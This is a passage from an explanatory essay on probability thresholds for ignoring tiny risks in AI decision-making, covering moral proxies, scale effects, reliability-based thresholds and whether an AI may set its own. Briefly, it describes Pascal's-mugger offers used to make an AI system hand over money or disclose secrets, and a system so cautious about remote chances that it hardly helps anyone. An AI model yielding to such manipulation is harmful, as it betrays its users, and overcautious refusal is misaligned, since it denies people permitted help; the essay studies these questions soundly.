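| Who sets ε | Main reason in favour | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The designer | Controls the system and can foresee its total effect | Imposes one attitude on people who may not share it |
| The user | Often bears the consequences, and reasonable users differ | Can put other people at risk |
| The people affected | Their lives or money are at stake | They are hard to identify and may disagree |
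| A public authority | Can hold every company to the same standard | May choose a number that suits few particular tasks |

Thoma argues that the choice depends on whom the system acts for, a question she calls the moral proxy problem. A self-driving car might act for its owner, who would otherwise be driving, or for the designers and regulators who control thousands of cars at once. This matters because a choice that looks reasonable when made once can look unreasonable when repeated many times.

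In one of Thoma's examples, an automated rescue centre can send its team to only one of two accidents. At the first, the team will certainly save one person. At the second, it has a 50% chance of saving three people and otherwise saves nobody. Many human coordinators would choose the first accident, and Thoma sees nothing irrational or immoral in that. But suppose a designer must settle a hundred independent cases like this in advance, all in the same way. Always choosing the certain rescue saves 100 people, while always taking the gamble saves 150 on average, with a less than 0.5% chance of saving fewer than 100. The designer should clearly choose the gamble.

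Both answers to the moral proxy problem have drawbacks. If each system is as cautious as an individual would be, more people will almost certainly die overall. If each system follows the designer's policy, it will sometimes save nobody when it could have saved someone for certain, and its user may have to live with a decision they would never have made. Thoma also thinks it is unfair to hold people responsible for choices that make sense only from someone else's position, which is a problem for the common view that designers and users share responsibility. One reason to favor the user's side is that governments and companies arguably shouldn't impose one answer where reasonable people disagree.

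Clatterbuck and colleagues, whose work OpenAI funded, describe two general models for AI systems that carry out complex actions with little supervision. A *proxy agent* represents its user and copies the user's attitude to risk. With an *off-the-shelf tool*, the developer sets or tightly limits the attitude, and users choose among tools as savers choose between cautious and aggressive pension funds. Many arrangements fall in between. A developer could let a system learn its user's attitude but block unreasonable ones, start every system from a default that adjusts slightly to its user, or set different attitudes for booking restaurants and investing savings.

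Copying the user's threshold within limits comes closest to Monton's own view, except that the developer decides what is "within reason". This seems acceptable when only the user bears the risk, but many decisions affect other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is so cautious about being late that their car drives 30 miles an hour over the speed limit, which puts pedestrians in danger.

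A system that defers to everyone its decisions affect can make them worse off as a group, even when they all agree. Suppose everyone in the inverse lottery described earlier has Buffon's threshold, so each ignores the 1 in 10,000 chance of being the one who pays. Assistants that defer to them will take all 10,000 tickets, and the group is certain to lose money. Thoma reports more general results, by Simon Blessenohl and others, showing that respecting everyone's attitude to risk can be incompatible with preferring whatever is sure to turn out better overall.

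The fourth option has the oldest precedent. Jakob Bernoulli wanted magistrates to fix the level of moral certainty for judges. A judge who could set the level in each case could demand more certainty before convicting a friend than before convicting a stranger. Designers face a similar temptation, because a higher threshold lets them skip more precautions and save money. A public threshold would remove that temptation and stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones.

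An authority also has to consider how often people will use its threshold. If judges convict whenever they are at least 99.9% certain, the stricter of Bernoulli's two suggestions, up to one conviction in 1,000 will be mistaken. That may be tolerable in a small town that convicts ten people a year, but a country that convicts 100,000 could expect up to 100 mistaken convictions a year.

### A billion decisions a day

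An AI system can make far more decisions than any court. Suppose a system makes a billion (10^9) decisions a day, and each carries a separate risk just below the system's threshold. The table compares the expected number of ignored events for this system with the number for a person who makes 20 such decisions a day for 60 years (about 438,000 decisions).

| Threshold | Expected events for the system | Expected events for the person |
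|---|---|---|
| Buffon, 1 in 10,000 | 100,000 a day | 44 in a lifetime |
| Condorcet, 1 in 144,768 | About 6,900 a day | 3 in a lifetime |
| 1 in a million | 1,000 a day | 0.4 in a lifetime |
| 1 in 10 billion | One every 10 days | 1 in 23,000 lifetimes |
| Monton, 1 in 2 quadrillion | One in about 5,500 years | 1 in 4.6 billion lifetimes |

These are upper limits, since most decisions carry no risk near the threshold. If only one decision in a thousand carried such a risk, the system with a threshold of one in a million would ignore one event a day instead of 1,000. That might be acceptable if the event were a misdirected parcel, but not if it were a death.

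A threshold that suits one person's life can therefore be much too high for a widely copied system. The designer could adjust for this by judging many decisions together, as a driver might judge a lifetime of trips. If the designer's threshold is one in a million and a day's decisions are treated as one, the system has to consider any risk above about 10^-15 in a single decision. Treating a year's decisions as one lowers the figure to about 3 × 10^-18, which is stricter than Monton's threshold.

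This adjustment works only for independent risks, and copies of the same system may share a flaw. If each of the day's billion decisions has its own one-in-a-million chance of causing a death, close to 1,000 people will die every day. If there is instead a one-in-a-million chance each day that a hidden fault makes all billion decisions fatal, the expected number of deaths is the same, but probably nobody will die for centuries, though a billion people could die at once. Grouping the day's decisions makes the first danger impossible to ignore but leaves the probability of the second at one in a million. A designer whose threshold is slightly above that will still ignore the second danger, although it would be a much worse disaster.

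Scale also affects whether a system should pursue unlikely benefits. Suppose an assistant can give its user $1 for certain or a one-in-a-million chance of $2 million. If it faces a billion such choices and gambles every time, about 1,000 users win and the total payout is about $2 billion, compared with $1 billion from the safe option. The gambles are almost certain to pay more in total, so by Thoma's argument, the designer should have the assistant gamble. But 999,999 users in every million end up with nothing. A user whose threshold is above one in a million would object to the gamble, and a system acting for that user would choose the certain $1.

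If the chance of winning is 10^-16, even the designer's argument fails. With a billion gambles a day, the system would win about once every 27,000 years on average, and until it won, its users would lose a billion dollars a day, however large the prize was. The number of decisions roughly determines how small a chance repetition can justify taking. For smaller chances, a designer who wants to avoid fanaticism still needs a threshold or a limit on utility.

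### A threshold based on the system's own reliability

Razdan, in *Bounding the Long Tail*, proposes a way to set an AI system's threshold without appealing to anyone's preferences. Razdan worries that people could use offers like the mugger's to make a system that maximises expected utility hand over money or disclose secrets. The proposed solution builds on Nicholas Smith's permission to discount:

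1. Any system has some probability of complete failure, for example because of faulty hardware, corrupted software or deception. For a well-designed system, this might be 10^-10.
2. If a hypothesis is less likely than that, any apparent evidence for it is better explained by a failure of the system.
3. Evidence can therefore never make the hypothesis more likely than a failure, so considering it can't help the system to decide.
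4. So the system should ignore any hypothesis less likely than its own failure, which means that ε should be at least 10^-10.

A threshold of 10^-10 would protect the system from Pascal's mugger, and engineers could base it on measured failure rates. But when the system observes something less probable than that, a malfunction isn't always the better explanation. Any particular order of a shuffled deck of cards is far less likely than 10^-10, yet a system that turns the cards over and reads them should believe what it sees. A malfunction might produce a wrong reading, but it would be very unlikely to produce that exact one. The argument for the threshold works only where the evidence is about as likely given a failure as it is given the hypothesis, which may be true of a stranger's claim to have magical powers.

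The third step has a separate problem. A remote danger can matter to a decision even if no evidence will ever confirm it. Suppose a car's control system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of malfunctioning on either of two routes, and its brakes have a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing. The possible malfunction gives no reason to choose between the routes, but the chance of brake failure is still a reason to avoid the steeper one.

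Razdan's two conditions on ε can also conflict. Following Smith, Razdan says that ε should be no higher than the probability of the most likely outcome, so that the system never ignores every outcome of a gamble. In a lottery with a trillion equally likely results, that limit is 10^-12. But Razdan also requires ε to be at least 10^-10, so no value meets both conditions. Tail discounting would avoid the conflict because it doesn't apply the threshold to each outcome separately.

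Linking the threshold to a system's failure rate would also perversely lead the least reliable systems to ignore the most risks, when their designers should give them the least freedom to do so. A system that fails once in 1,000 decisions would have to ignore every danger less likely than that, while a more reliable system would take many of those dangers into account.

Razdan suggests that a committee of independent agents could use a lower threshold, because a majority is very unlikely to fail at once. If each of three agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance that at least two fail is about 3 in a million. But three copies of one model might all make the same mistake, and then the chance stays close to 1 in 1,000.

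Razdan considers the objection that the system might ignore a grave danger, such as a nuclear meltdown, and replies that most catastrophes are far more likely than 10^-10 and that specialised safety analyses can use other thresholds. The total risk of a catastrophe may be that high, but a single action often changes the risk by much less. On Kosonen's estimates, a $10,000 donation to pandemic prevention changes the risk by far less than 10^-10, so a system that compared donations by the difference they make would ignore that effect. If safety analysts may use a different threshold, somebody has to choose it, and the system's failure rate no longer determines which threshold to use.

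A more modest version of the proposal, which would still be useful, is that designers shouldn't let large decisions depend on a system's estimate of a 10^-15 chance if the system is wrong far more often than that. This is close to Clatterbuck's suggestion that agents may round a probability down to zero when their evidence can't distinguish it from zero. Rounding down is one sensible response to an untrustworthy estimate, but the system could also ask a person to decide, or treat the danger as more likely than it estimated.

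### A threshold of the AI's own

If several thresholds are permissible and each agent may choose among them, perhaps an AI that counts as an agent may choose too. Thoma sets this possibility aside by considering only systems that aren't morally responsible for what they do, and so act on someone else's behalf. Clatterbuck and colleagues think an accountable agent must understand the moral importance of its actions and be able to defend them or change them in response to criticism. In 2024, they did not expect AI systems to meet these conditions soon.

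Being accountable wouldn't give an AI full permission to choose its own threshold for others. Accountable human professionals have some freedom to follow their own judgement, and a doctor needn't order every test an anxious patient wants. But few people think a surgeon may ignore a 1 in 20,000 risk to a patient just because the surgeon ignores risks of that size on a bicycle. An AI that acts for other people would be in the surgeon's position, and Buchak's rule would apply to it as it does to anyone.

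The permission would make more sense for choices that affected only the AI, if it had interests of its own. Even then, Monton's reason for discounting, that people only live once, would be hard to apply, because it is unclear whether a system that runs as a million copies has one life or a million. A gamble that failed for nearly all the copies but paid off hugely for a few might be sensible if they cared only about their total outcome, but each copy would have Monton's reason to refuse it if it cared only about itself.

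It is also unclear what would make the choice the AI's own. Its attitude to tiny probabilities would come from its training, so leaving the choice to the AI might mean leaving it to the designer, who may never have thought about it. And if copies of the AI could adopt different thresholds, they could give opposite advice to users with identical problems.

### Numbers and words

A numerical threshold is easy to add to a program that already lists possible outcomes and their probabilities. Razdan suggests a screening step that deletes every outcome with a probability below ε before the program compares its options. The program would still need a rule for dividing up outcomes, or a way of removing the tails of the distribution.

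A language model that is asked to plan a journey or write some code needn't produce such a list. A designer could instruct it to ignore chances below one in a million, but the model would then have to distinguish a chance of one in a million from one in ten million, in situations where nobody has measured how often the outcomes occur. It might also output a probability but not act on it. So giving the model a threshold doesn't guarantee that it will apply it.

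Testing can't show that a risk is below a very low threshold. If an event never happens in n independent trials, a tester can be 95% confident that its probability is below about 3/n. Showing that a risk is below one in a million therefore requires about 3 million trials without a failure, which is feasible for many kinds of software. Showing that a risk is below Monton's threshold requires about 6 quadrillion, or more than 16,000 years of testing at a billion trials a day. When a threshold is too low to test, designers have to rely on a theory of how the system works.

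Copying a user's threshold is harder still. Clatterbuck and colleagues consider learning attitudes to risk from people's behaviour or from their answers to questions, and warn that hypothetical choices don't predict actual ones. Neither method would reveal much about ε, because people seldom face a choice that depends on whether they ignore a one-in-a-billion chance. They also suggest that when something goes badly, a system could tell its user how likely that was and ask whether to keep making such decisions. This could work if the chance was 20%, but if it was one in a million, the user would almost certainly never be asked.

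Publishing different systems' records so that users can compare them has the same limitation. The pension funds that Clatterbuck and colleagues use as a model show maximum losses of 14% for a cautious portfolio and 44.4% for an aggressive one, based on returns from 1970 to 2014. Savers can learn a lot about ordinary bad years from 45 years of returns, but very little about a loss that happens once in 10,000 years.

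Designers can also set attitudes to risk in words. Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) to train its Claude models. The document mostly explains how Claude should act and why, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When Claude's aims conflict, it should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Razdan has a similar worry about unreliable systems but responds with a system that ignores whatever is less likely than its own failure, whereas Anthropic wants people to remain able to correct the model when it fails.

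A firm rule can make a threshold unnecessary in some cases. If a system must never help with a certain kind of attack, a mugger can't get its help by promising an enormous reward, and nobody has to estimate the chance that the mugger will pay. But a rule against causing a disaster still requires a judgement about small probabilities. Almost any useful answer has a remote chance of contributing to a disaster. A chemistry lesson, for example, might reach a student who misuses it. A system that counted every such chance as a violation could hardly help anyone, so its designer has to decide, in numbers or in words, which chances it may disregard.
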